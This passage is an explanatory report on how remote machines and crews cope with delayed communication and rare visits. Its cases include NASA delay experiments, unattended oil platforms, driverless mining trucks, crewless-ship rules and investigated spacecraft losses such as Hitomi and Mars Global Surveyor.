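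Caution seems to have become less of an obstacle, at least for driving, since Perseverance uses autonomous navigation for 90% of its distance. Getting new software approved is still slow. The team began work on global localization in 2023 and first used it in regular operations in 2026. Updating the ground software and testing that everything still worked took nine months. The first full tests on Mars ran in "shadow mode", in which the rover calculated its position but did not use the result.

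Some of that delay was clearly worthwhile, because the shadow tests revealed the damaged memory. Culture therefore does not explain all of NASA's slowness.

The other two reasons seem to hold up better. Global localization adds another separate function rather than the integrated autonomy that Amini and colleagues wanted. It was also possible only because the helicopter had left a fast processor unused, which Vandi Verma, who led the work, called "almost like a gift". A coordinated programme would not have to rely on spare hardware happening to be available. One rover is limited evidence, though, especially on whether teams competing for new missions now feel safer proposing autonomy.

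### Crews with a five-minute delay

Controllers on Earth command most of the space station's systems and handle most of its faults. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes a 2012 experiment that tested what happens when controllers can't respond quickly. It took place in a mock spacecraft at NASA's Johnson Space Center. An astronaut who had flown in space commanded each of the four crews, and experienced trainers and flight controllers filled the other three places in each crew. Eight controllers supported them from another building.

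Each run covered the same two hours of a quiet day on the way home from an asteroid. The crew had 12 jobs, such as refilling a water tank and using an outside camera to look for meteoroid damage. Some runs went smoothly. In others, a valve and a power converter failed, or a crew member acted out a medical emergency. The study mainly compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds, with ten runs at each.

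In half the runs, the crew worked much as space station crews do, with voice communication, procedures in static documents and simple alarms. In the other half, they had text messaging, software that suggested the cause of a fault, and electronic procedures that showed people on the ground which step the crew had reached.

Crews rated their workload from 1 to 10, where 3 or below was satisfactory. With the older tools, the average rose from 3.25 at the shorter delay to 4.1 at the longer one. With the new tools, it fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Crews said the extra work came partly from starting new jobs while they waited for answers about old ones, and then having to remember where they had been in each.

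The controllers did not benefit as much. Their workload appeared to rise with delay whichever tools they had, though the result was only marginally significant. Several said the new displays gave them more to watch. Both groups found coordination harder at the longer delay and easier with the new tools.

The delay hardly affected how much the crews got done. On average, they completed about one fewer job with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second one. Frank and colleagues think the experiment makes delay look less harmful than it is. The mock spacecraft was much simpler than a real one, and participants rated its realism at 3.1 out of 5. They nearly always had attention to spare, so they could make up for the delay by trying harder, but a crew in a real emergency might have none left.

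The experiment had other weaknesses that Frank and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped the runs with lunar delays from the comparison because they could not separate the effect of the delay from that of the controllers' training. They also tested the new tools together, so they could not tell which ones helped. The published analysis combines quiet days with days that had faults or medical emergencies, when a difference would matter most.

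Practice might also explain some of the improvement, because crews always used the older tools first and then repeated the same combination of delay and scenario type with the new ones. But practice does not easily explain why the new tools removed the increase in workload at the longer delay.

It is uncertain whether text messages help when communication is delayed. Many participants liked them because they could read an answer when they were ready. Karasinski's summary of Fischer and Mosier's laboratory study also suggests that voice was the main problem under delay. But in *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, Vera, McTigue and colleagues (2022) summarise the same study as finding no difference in performance between text and voice.

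### Replaying real emergencies with a delay

Simulated faults can be too easy, so another NASA team studied real ones. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) searched transcripts and other records for moments when people on the ground had to act quickly, then worked out what would have happened with a longer communication delay.

On Apollo 16, controllers noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they caught on something. If signals had taken six seconds each way, the warning might have come too late. A snagged strap would not end a mission, but Parisi and colleagues suspect that many small mistakes could add up.

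Apollo 13 was much more serious. After an oxygen tank exploded, controllers believed the main spacecraft had about 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save their navigation data, using procedures that normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedures as they went and read out the changes, while the crew repeated each one back and asked questions. With a 14-second wait in each exchange, 20 exchanges would have used up almost five of the 18 minutes.

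A cooling failure on the International Space Station in 2013 is the most relevant case for Mars. One of the two external cooling loops became too cold and its pump shut down automatically, and the other loop could not cool everything. Leaving the first loop off risked overheating equipment, but running it too cold could freeze water in a heat exchanger and let toxic ammonia leak into the crew's living space. More than 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour.

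A controller restarted the pump while others decided what to switch off, and the astronauts carried on with their normal day. The loop stayed too cold because a valve would not move to the right position. The valve had no position sensor, so its reported position was calculated from the flow. Controllers and engineers worked in shifts around the clock for about two weeks, until astronauts replaced the pump unit on a spacewalk.

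Parisi and colleagues imagined the same failure with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. Two of the four crew members would have to restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and one checking. The other two would decide which systems to shut down. When the restart failed, the crew would have to test the valve themselves, because controllers would not risk sending commands without knowing the ship's current state. Vera and colleagues allow 15 minutes for people on the ground to work on the problem, so the first advice from Earth would reach the crew about 55 minutes after the ship sent the data it was based on.

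From such cases, the researchers estimated which jobs would have to move to the crew as the delay grows:

| Round-trip delay | What moves to the crew |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Piloting and other direct manual control |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex tasks without live correction from Earth |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions, such as restarting a critical system |
| About 10 minutes | Managing the ship and dealing with unexpected faults |

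They call these values notional because no crewed mission has tested delays above about three seconds. The study also involved no crews, so it shows where current working methods would fail but not how well astronauts would cope. In the 2012 experiment, crews working with the longer delay, a ten-minute round trip (the last row of the table), finished nearly all their work. This is most likely because their faults were much easier to fix than the 2013 failure, which had no obvious cause and was not fixed by the standard procedure.

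### Gaps in the research

Few studies come close to testing a crew on a problem like that. In a 2024 literature review, Parisi and colleagues found no tests of problem-solving at the longest Mars delay. They classed 28 of the review's 32 results as Mars-like, but that category starts at a delay of 30 seconds, so much of it is far less demanding than a real trip.

Researchers have studied lunar delays even less. The review team also examined 92 simulated missions and found only one with any delay in the lunar range, the Mars-500 isolation experiment. No findings specific to that delay have been published. In the air traffic study, the review's only experiment at a lunar delay, controllers found conversations with pilots less acceptable with a five-second delay than with a one-second delay. The pilots were actors, and the task involved no repairs. Parisi and colleagues describe their review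 as preliminary and planned laboratory tests with delays of up to ten seconds to fill part of the gap.

Vera and colleagues criticize the wider field for problems including small samples, weak controls and inconsistent definitions of terms such as "contingency". They consider the evidence good enough to show that the risk is high, but not to show which remedies work.

### What a control room provides

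Vera and colleagues count more than 85 specialists from 22 disciplines available to the space station, with about 660 years of combined experience at their consoles. A Mars crew of four could learn the basic procedures for most systems, but would not have seen the same equipment go wrong in dozens of ways. Some of the data that engineers used in 2013, including manufacturing records, was available only on the ground.

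The number of people available matters as much as what they know. In 2013, people restarted the pump, moved equipment to other cooling and investigated the valve at the same time. Four astronauts could do this for a few hours if they dropped everything else. They could not keep it up day and night for two weeks, because no second shift could take over while they slept.

From 2000 to 2019, the International Space Station had 33 equipment incidents that needed urgent diagnosis, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a crew would face about five on an 1,100-day trip to Mars. The number could be lower because a Mars ship would be smaller, or higher because the ship would be newer and less familiar to its operators.

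On a Mars mission, people on the ground would still do any work that could wait. Vera and colleagues expect them to always have more expertise than the crew. The crew would therefore mainly need to stabilise the ship and keep it safe until advice arrived, which is still more than crews do today.

### Aids for faults and illness

The fault-diagnosis program in the 2012 experiment, the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), was meant to provide some of that missing expertise. It used a model of how the mock spacecraft's electrical parts were connected and which readings each failure would affect. An ordinary alarm indicates only that a reading is outside its limits, but ACAWS compared many readings, worked out which parts could be at fault, and recommended a procedure. If it could not identify a single part, it listed the possible ones.

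The Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) was useful when a 28-volt power converter failed. The crew's display still showed the converter's switch as on, but the equipment it powered had gone off. One crew member said that ACAWS recommended a procedure and that the crew finished it before controllers confirmed it was the right one. A crew at Mars would need this kind of help. However, the crews tried all the new tools at once, so the only evidence for the effect of ACAWS on its own is participants' comments.

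A program like this can recognise only the failures that engineers have described in its model, and the station's valve in 2013 behaved in a way that nobody had expected. A list of possible causes might still have saved a small crew a good deal of time in working through more than 30 alarms. Some engineers have since tried language models on spacecraft faults, which brings different risks.

Medical aids have had less testing. In the 2012 experiment, the sick crew member had either a kidney stone or trouble passing urine, and the crew used ultrasound to investigate. They had electronic procedures and text messages in some runs, but ACAWS covered only the electrical system. Frank and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts guided untrained people through ultrasound scans with a delay of up to five seconds, and the images were just as good. That would work from the Moon but not from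 Mars. Surgery tolerates less delay. According to Vera and colleagues, remote operations were impossible with a delay of more than one second in trials at an undersea base.

In 2025, NASA and Google announced an early version of an AI assistant for a crew's medical officer. Doctors tried it on three invented cases: an ankle injury, ear pain and pain in the side. These are sensible first tests, but a crew could probably manage all three for an hour while waiting for a doctor on Earth. An onboard aid would matter most for an illness that becomes dangerous within an hour.

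## How far do remote industrial sites on Earth run without people?

Many remote industrial sites on Earth can contact an expert in under a second but wait months for a visit or a heavy delivery. They show how logistic isolation affects a site when communication is good. Their owners have usually kept remote staff in charge, chosen equipment that rarely needs attention and stored plenty of supplies. Highly autonomous machines are less common, and slow deliveries are rarely the reason for using them.

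The table compares seven cases. The rows for the ship and the reactor describe what regulators allow or have proposed rather than common practice.

| Site | Link to people | Time between visits or deliveries | Decisions made on site | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended oil platform | Cable to a staffed platform | 6 to 12 months | Emergency shutdown | Safety systems keep working and can close the wells |
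| Driverless trucks in Australia | Wireless on site, fast line to Perth | Staff on site every day | Steering and stopping for obstacles | Trucks stop |
| Vehicle living on the seabed | Cable at its dock, sound elsewhere | Months to a year | Following a route, avoiding obstacles | It returns to the dock or another agreed point |
| Arctic mine | Satellite | Days by air, about a year for heavy freight | Nearly everything, by staff | Staff carry on |
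| South Pole in winter | Satellite, for part of the day on some links | About 8 months | Nearly everything, by staff | Staff carry on |
| Crewless cargo ship | Satellite or coastal radio | Length of the voyage | Steering and avoiding collisions, if approved | It enters a fallback state chosen in advance |
| Microreactor at a remote site | Depends on the design | Possibly years between refuellings | Automatic shutdown and cooling | Depends on the licence |

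### Platforms with nobody aboard

Oseberg H, a platform in the Norwegian North Sea, has no living quarters or toilet. It holds the valves on top of a group of oil wells and sends the oil elsewhere for processing. According to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, staff normally monitor and operate it from a control room on another platform, Oseberg A. AOG Digital's *Unmanned Platform Starts Production at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* reports that the owner, Equinor, planned to send maintenance workers once or twice a year.

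Visits can be this rare because the platforms have so little equipment to maintain. Offshore Engineer's *Less is more* explains that such a platform typically gets its power, chemicals and control signals from a larger installation through an umbilical, a bundle of cables and pipes. Platforms with more equipment need more frequent visits. In a classification by the engineering firm Ramboll, which Offshore Technology summarises, the unattended platforms with the most equipment can run for only a few weeks between visits.

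If gas leaks or a fire starts, detectors on a platform can trigger a shutdown without a command from the control room. Safety valves in the wells typically need hydraulic pressure to stay open, and a spring closes them if the pressure fails. The shutdown does not require a diagnosis of what went wrong. A closed well loses money every day, but it can safely stay closed until a ship brings someone to inspect it.

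Visits can be dangerous. Workers reach Oseberg H by a gangway from a service vessel, which the regulator, Havtil, notes is also their main means of evacuation. Havtil is investigating an incident in which the platform lost its gangway connection. Equinor therefore has both safety and financial reasons to limit visits.

### Mines run from Perth

Mining companies in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, use driverless trucks and trains. Operators control the trucks from rooms on site and in Perth, according to a regulator's statement in Fully Loaded, an Australian trucking magazine. Perth is about 1,500 kilometres away, but a signal can travel there and back through optical fibre in about 15 milliseconds. People still work at the mines, servicing the trucks and driving other vehicles around them.

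The trucks have to make some decisions themselves because the time to criticality is so short. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck covers about 11 metres a second, so a person watching a screen could not reliably stop it for an obstacle. The truck uses onboard sensors to detect obstacles and stops itself, while people and planning software in the control room decide where it goes.

Even an onboard reaction can come too late. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a driverless truck travelling at about that speed when it hit a water cart on a night shift. A control room operator had sent the truck round a turning loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The cart had a display of the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but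 could not stop in time, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. WorkSafe WA blamed poor procedures for planning and assigning roads, among other causes. Better obstacle detection or a road sign might have helped.

A 2019 collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine is better evidence that local judgement matters. Two driverless trucks hit each other in the rain, one at about 14 kilometres an hour and the other at 27. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions to the trucks because the weather changed so suddenly. The link was fast enough to apply them, but nobody did so in time. Software that detected the loss of grip and slowed the trucks by itself could have helped, and a good human driver would probably have slowed down too.

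### When a stopped machine starts again

The trucks stop when they lose their link. In 2021, this nearly led to serious injuries after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed, according to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, then the Western Australian mining regulator.

Two driverless trucks stopped because vehicles around them had lost communication, and the control system kept a protective "safety bubble" around each vehicle it could no longer track. The two trucks were still in communication, but staff believed that none of the driverless trucks nearby could resume work, so two operators went to drive them away manually. Staff then deactivated the vehicles that had lost communication, one by one. Deactivating the last one removed the final bubble just as the operators were about to board, so the trucks sounded their horns twice and carried on with their previous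 instructions. One operator climbed into a cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had been in "exception mode", waiting for an obstruction to clear. Suspending them would have kept them still. From the ground, a waiting truck looks much like a suspended one except for its indicator lights, which the operators did not notice. DMIRS also found that people could override functions meant as critical safety controls, that the network had little backup, and that earlier communication faults might have made the operators less cautious. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field.

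A much larger accident also happened because a stopped train started moving again. On 5 November 2018, a loaded BHP ore train stopped with a fault, and its driver climbed out to inspect it. BHP later explained that the electric brakes had released automatically after an hour, while he was still outside. The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019) reports that a rail gang sent to help had started putting handbrakes on a different train. The runaway train travelled more than 90 kilometres before staff in Perth deliberately derailed it.

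Even at an average of 120 kilometres an hour, that distance takes 45 minutes, so people 1,500 kilometres away had time to choose where the train would crash. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and two kilometres of track. *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of its official investigation, attributes the accident partly to BHP's handling of change and risk, and partly to unclear instructions to drivers about a safety-critical step. The train had a driver, so the accident is weak evidence about driverless trains, but it shows how much a distant control room can do with a working link.

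Less is certain about a May 2024 collision involving one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains. *Fully loaded Rio Tinto's autonomous train crashes in Australia* gives two versions. The company said its loaded train had hit stationary wagons, while the rail safety regulator said a recovery train had reportedly run into the driverless train it was supposed to retrieve. If the regulator's version is right, this accident also happened while people were recovering a stopped machine. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reports that Rio Tinto suspended a procedure called "on-site override" after the collision. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that the regulator was still investigating that July.

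### Vehicles that live on the seabed

Industrial sites generally have good communication, and underwater vehicles are the main exception. Oil companies have begun to keep inspection vehicles on the seabed for months at a time so they do not need to send a ship for every job. Between jobs, the vehicle sits in a dock, where a cable charges it and gives people ashore a fast link to it.

Away from the dock, the vehicle usually has to communicate by sound. The delay is a few seconds, but the low data rate is a bigger problem. At 5 kilobits per second, a plausible rate for an acoustic link, a one-megabyte photograph takes nearly half an hour to send. Operators can tell the vehicle to come back but cannot steer it by video, so it must follow its route, avoid obstacles and judge whether it has enough battery to return by itself. For delicate work such as turning a valve, operators can use a tether,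 or a light-based link that is much faster but works only at short range.

If an underwater vehicle loses its communication link, surfacing can be dangerous because a ship or platform may be overhead, so the usual plan is for it to return to its dock or wait at an agreed point. A vehicle that inspects a pipeline for three hours and then docks has an oversight interval of roughly three hours, even if no ship visits for a year.

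Scientific vehicles can go much longer without supervision. Benthic Rover II, built by the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, crawls across the Pacific floor about 4,000 metres down. A ship recovers it once a year, and about every three months a robotic surface craft collects a status report from it by sound. In between, the rover repeatedly checks the current, moves about ten metres, photographs the mud and measures how much oxygen the organisms in it consume. It can work alone for months because it does one job in a place where little changes quickly.

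### A year's supplies at once

The diamond mines of Canada's Northwest Territories have relied on a winter road that runs mostly over frozen lakes and opens for about two months a year. In that time, trucks bring the whole year's fuel, explosives ingredients and heavy equipment. Red Dog, a zinc mine in Alaska, has a shipping season of around 100 days, so it has to store the supplies it needs for the other nine months and the ore concentrate it produces during them.

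Aircraft reduce the number of spares a mine must keep, but only for parts that fit aboard. For the pump in the earlier calculation, one spare is enough if a replacement can arrive by air within a week, but the mine needs three if the replacement has to wait a year for the road. Fuel is the hardest supply to bring in by air because a mine uses so much. In 2006, a warm winter closed the Canadian road early, and the mines had to fly in fuel and other cargo at great expense.

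Manufacturing at these mines is mostly ordinary workshop work. Staff weld cracked truck bodies, machine simple parts and rebuild worn equipment. Many mines also mix explosives on site from ammonium nitrate and fuel, which are safer to transport and store separately. The mines still depend on imported engines, electronics and ingredients for explosives.

At the South Pole, about 40 people spend the winter with no scheduled flights from mid-February until around the end of October. They start the winter with enough fuel and food to last until spring, plus a reserve. For water, they melt ice deep under the station with waste heat from the generators. If a generator fails, they have to repair it or run another one.

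Advice can reach an isolated station more easily than supplies can, as an illness in 1999 showed. The station's only doctor, Jerri Nielsen, found a lump in her breast after the last flight had left. She took tissue samples from herself with help from colleagues who had no medical training, and specialists in the United States examined images of the samples by satellite link. A plane dropped the drugs by parachute in July because it could not safely land. She left in October.

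The British Antarctic Survey began leaving Halley VI, its station on a floating ice shelf, empty each winter in 2017, because cracks had formed in the ice and evacuating people in the dark would be so difficult. Engineers later installed a small gas turbine to power scientific instruments through the winter and a satellite link to send the data. The control system has to keep the turbine running and the equipment warm, which requires reliable automation but no ability to choose new goals.

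### Rules for crewless ships

A ship in mid-ocean cannot always respond to a lost link by stopping, because another vessel may be heading towards it. Two ships approaching head-on at 20 knots each close a gap of 6 nautical miles in nine minutes. A satellite link is fast enough for a person ashore to steer clear, but a ten-minute outage could be too long.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt binding rules by 1 July 2030 and bring them into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments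 can decide whether and how to apply the code.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore do work that a crew would normally do. Every ship should have a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board. The navigation system may draw up a voyage plan but should not use it until the master approves it. The system may avoid collisions by itself, as long as it follows the international collision rules.

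The Code also says that a ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a "fallback state", chosen and tested in advance, that does not create an intolerable risk. Loss of communication can be a reason to enter one. A ship might slow down, hold its position or anchor in shallow water. Designers may need to provide more than one option, because a response that is safe in the open sea could be dangerous in a busy strait.

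Under the Code, people responsible for a crewless ship should "always be able and prepared to take over". This is in some tension with the chapter on connectivity, which allows for the link to fail. While the link is down, the master remains responsible but cannot intervene. The fallback state has to cover that period, so approving it in advance is probably the most important decision about the ship's autonomy.

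The Code also calls for backup equipment, since a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to replace a fuel pump that fails halfway across the Pacific. People ashore can diagnose the fault, but the ship needs another pump already connected. An empty lunar base would need the same kind of backup.

### Reactors that could run without an operator on site

Microreactors are small nuclear reactors, often meant to be built in a factory and taken to where people need power. On 1 May 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, a proposed set of rules known as Part 57. Possible uses of microreactors include powering remote communities and military bases, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

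The NRC's rules for conventional power reactors require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. According to the NRC's summary of Part 57, applicants could instead propose designs and procedures for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

This was still only a proposal in autumn 2026. The NRC invited comments until 15 June, including on remote and autonomous operation. That autumn, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor rule completed under a 2025 order to speed up licensing, which implies that Part 57 was not yet final. A separate framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to slides by the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group. It also loosens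 some requirements for operators, but that does not mean the NRC has approved an unattended reactor.

To qualify for Part 57, a reactor would have to keep the radiation dose at the site boundary in an accident within 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. It could contain no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material. According to the National Law Review, the fuel limit partly addresses decay heat, which a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down. A reactor that generates 10 megawatts of heat still produces about 600 kilowatts immediately after shutdown and around 50 kilowatts a day later. If this heat can escape through the walls without pumps or operators, losing the communications link is much less serious. A reactor would thus qualify mainly because an accident could do limited harm, regardless of how sophisticated its control software was.

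### Whether rare visits lead to independent machines

Oseberg H and Halley support the idea that rare visits lead to reliable equipment and remote supervision more often than to machines that make their own decisions. The machines at both sites run for months without a repair crew, but people design them to do a few predictable tasks, and people choose what the machines do next. The reactor proposal takes much the same approach.

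The Pilbara trucks make more decisions than either, even though people are on site every day. Their owners automated them to save labour and keep them moving through breaks and shift changes. Isolation contributed only indirectly, by making it expensive to fly workers to the mines and house them there.

Arctic mines and the South Pole station are less clear evidence that isolation determines how much autonomy a site needs. People there exercise a great deal of independent judgement. Late deliveries have therefore made skilled people on site more valuable, which is easy to miss if autonomy means only software.

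Poor communication is a better predictor of which machines need to decide for themselves. A seabed vehicle must navigate alone because sound carries too little data to steer it remotely, and a ship must be able to avoid a collision during an outage. But Benthic Rover II needs only a simple routine, even though people contact it only a few times a year. The need for autonomy depends as much on how quickly the surroundings change and whether the machine can stop safely as it does on the link.

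These cases are a biased sample because companies first remove people from sites where the work is simple enough to run remotely, and keep them at complicated ones. The success of an unattended platform with hardly any equipment therefore does not show that a chemical plant could run without people.

A lunar base between crews would be the space site most like Oseberg H. Signals would be delayed by seconds, and visits would be months apart. Its designers could copy the platform's simplicity and its remote control room, but not its way of shutting down, because a closed oil well can wait for a ship without power, while an empty habitat needs heating. At Mars, the signal delay would often make remote control too slow as well.

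## How have machines failed while nobody could intervene?

A remote machine can fail because it does nothing about a fault, but in some well-investigated spacecraft losses, onboard software responded to a problem that did not exist, and its response destroyed the spacecraft or made it impossible to save. In each case, people had also made a mistake weeks, months or years earlier, with plenty of time to correct it.

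### Correcting a rotation that was not happening

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016. It orbited only about 575 kilometres up, but its main control station in Japan could contact it just five times a day. It broke up on 26 March, before JAXA had finished checking its equipment. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs that day from simulations and the telemetry of the last four contacts.

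The satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes and its orientation with a star tracker, a camera that recognises patterns of stars. Gyroscopes always have a small error, called drift. Hitomi's software estimated the drift by comparing the two instruments, then subtracted it from the gyroscope readings. After each turn towards a new target, the software restarted the estimate, which jumped and then settled as star data came in. On 26 March, the star tracker stopped supplying data just after the jump, probably because too few bright stars were in view, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour.

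The satellite was almost still, but its software subtracted a nonexistent drift and calculated that the satellite was turning. The software tried to cancel this rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy wheels whose spin turns the spacecraft the opposite way, and so set the satellite rotating.

The star tracker was working again within about four minutes. However, the software rejected any measurement that differed from the calculated orientation by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error in the calculated orientation passed that limit in less than three minutes, and from then on the software rejected the correct measurements.

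| Japanese time, 26 March | On the satellite | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | Turning towards a galaxy, all readings normal | Controllers in Japan in contact |
| About 04:10 | False rotation calculated, real rotation begins | No contact |
| 05:49–06:02 | Wrong orientation, low power | Station in Spain receives the data, but nobody monitors it |
| 07:31–07:44 | Still turning | The same |
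| 09:52–10:04 | Wheels close to their limit | Station in Australia receives the data, but nobody monitors it |
| 10:06–10:10 (estimated) | Safe mode starts and thrusters fire | No contact |
| About 10:37 (estimated) | Satellite breaks up | No contact |
| 16:40 | – | Controllers in Japan find no signal |

Electromagnets normally kept the wheels from spinning too fast by pushing against Earth's magnetic field, but they could not do this properly because the satellite was not facing the way the software calculated. By the last contact, the wheels held 112 units of angular momentum, close to their limit of 120. Minutes later, the satellite probably switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to stop any rotation and find the Sun.

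The thruster settings had been wrong since 28 February. The satellite had just extended a long boom, which changed how its mass was distributed, so engineers recalculated the settings. An operator at a support company copied numbers from one program into another without knowing that the negative ones had to be made positive. The programs were developers' tools and had no manual. One operator asked another to run a simulation but did not explain that the new settings needed checking, and JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had checked them. In JAXA's later simulations, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster and faster. Its solar panels would have snapped off at about 150 degrees a second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds.

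Telemetry supports the early part of this account well. No data exists for the last half hour, so the account of the thruster failure relies on simulation, although telescope observations of the wreckage roughly matched the calculated breaking speed.

People could first have noticed the fault at 05:49, more than four hours before the thrusters fired, but since 17 March JAXA had used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance. Noticing the fault might not have been enough, because JAXA normally sent commands only from Japan, where the next contact was at 16:40. It could perhaps have arranged an emergency command through another station, since it had sent commands around the clock during the first eleven days of the mission.

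More autonomy based on an independent measurement would have helped Hitomi. The spacecraft carried a Sun sensor, but its fault-detection software did not use it. The sensor was accurate over a range of only 20 degrees, while normal operation allowed 30, so using it might have triggered unnecessary safe modes and reduced observing time. JAXA's example of a better design has a sensor with a wider range and starts a safe mode that uses reaction wheels when the Sun is more than 30 degrees off. Hitomi would have passed that limit by about 7 a.m. at the latest, and it would not have needed its thrusters.

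Designers had also considered an automatic response for when the software stopped using star data. They decided people on the ground could watch for this instead, but the instructions never properly reached the operations team.

Earlier human review would have been simpler. A simulation before the upload on 28 February should have exposed the thruster error, and JAXA would then probably have lost only a few days of observations to safe mode. Less autonomy might also have been better. If Hitomi had not fired its thrusters automatically, it would have been short of power but still in one piece, though its battery might not have lasted until the afternoon.

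### A command error that lay hidden for five months

Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, went silent in November 2006 after operating for ten years. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal NASA review board, traces the likely cause to a tiny discrepancy that began in September 2005.

The orbiter had two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. One setting determined where the main antenna would point in contingency mode, the orbiter's safe mode. Engineers updated the two copies of this setting at different times and entered them with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but after a memory readout revealed it, the team tried to make the copies match in June 2006 and specified the wrong memory addresses. The new data removed the limits on how far the solar panels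 could turn and corrupted the antenna setting. The orbiter kept working normally because it did not yet need either setting.

On 2 November, a command to turn the panels away from the Sun, meant to control the orbiter's temperature, drove one of them against its end stop. Three automatic steps followed:

| Situation on board | What the software did | What was actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A solar panel stopped moving | Treated its drive as stuck, switched to the backup drive controller and entered contingency mode | The panel had reached its end stop |
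| A battery overheated | Treated it as overcharged and cut its charging short on every orbit | In contingency mode, the battery faced the Sun |
| The antenna needed to point at Earth | Used the stored direction | The stored direction was wrong |

The other battery could not power the orbiter alone. The board estimated that both were empty within about 12 hours, but NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* says 11 hours.

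Controllers knew almost at once that something had gone wrong. During a routine 13-minute contact that day, they saw numerous alarms, but the telemetry also showed the panel moving freely on the backup controller and gave no sign of immediate danger. They called in engineers immediately. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, they detected no signal. Equipment for a separate radio experiment had recorded a faint signal within hours of the fault, but nobody found the recording until the following week.

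The batteries still had charge when controllers lost contact, but the antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers could not see that one battery was overheating. By the end of the 13 minutes, it was probably too late to save the orbiter.

Checking the memory after the June upload would have given people five months to find the mistake. The board found that the team followed its procedures, but that the procedures were not good enough to catch the errors. It also thought the team should have periodically checked that the settings still suited the spacecraft. NASA had cut the mission's budget and staff as it extended the mission. The board considered such cuts a risk in general, but found no direct evidence that they caused the loss.

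The case for changing the orbiter's autonomy is less clear. Since the panel was moving again on the backup controller, staying in the normal orientation might have kept the antenna pointed at Earth and the battery out of the Sun. But staying there would have been dangerous if the panel had actually jammed where it got too little sunlight. Software that also checked whether the battery had warmed up just after the orbiter turned might have avoided the second mistake without weakening its response to a jammed panel.

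### When protective reactions trigger one another

The orbiter's reactions caused the damage in combination, though each was reasonable for the fault it was designed to handle. A spacecraft should turn to a safe orientation when a solar panel is stuck, and it should stop charging a battery that is overcharged.

When several systems protect themselves separately, their responses to one fault can combine to cause another. Suppose a faulty smoke detector in an empty lunar base falsely reports a fire, so the ventilation fans stop to avoid feeding it. Without moving air, the computers warm up, and their own protection shuts down the less important ones. One of those controls a heater on a water pipe. The pipe freezes and splits, even though every device except the detector did what its designers intended.

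Someone in the building would notice that there was no smoke and restart the fans. At a remote site, the chain of failures can continue until the next contact, when operators receive alarms about smoke, hot computers and a burst pipe all at once. They may conclude that several things failed separately, or that a real fire caused the other problems.

Testing each system alone will not reveal such a chain. Badger and colleagues divided their Mars ship into 12 subsystems, which form 66 pairs and 1,320 possible sequences in which a fault passes through three of them. Most of these sequences could never happen, but engineers have to know enough about the ship to rule them out. The study therefore calls working out the connections between systems early in the design its most important requirement, and recommends keeping those connections simple and tightly controlled.

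It also calls for an onboard manager, a program that can assess the whole ship by comparing events across systems. For example, it could detect that the computers became hot only after the fans stopped. The manager would need to be very reliable, because a mistaken conclusion about the ship could affect every system at once.

### Rejecting a sensor that was right

Hitomi's software ignored a working star tracker. Seven years later, the first lander from the Japanese company ispace crashed after its software also ignored a working sensor, which measured altitude. ispace (2023) published its findings a month later.

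The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres up at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. It was heading for a site inside Atlas crater, according to Mehta in the lunar exploration newsletter *Moon Monday #129*. When it crossed the crater's rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the measured altitude rose sharply because the ground dropped away beneath it.

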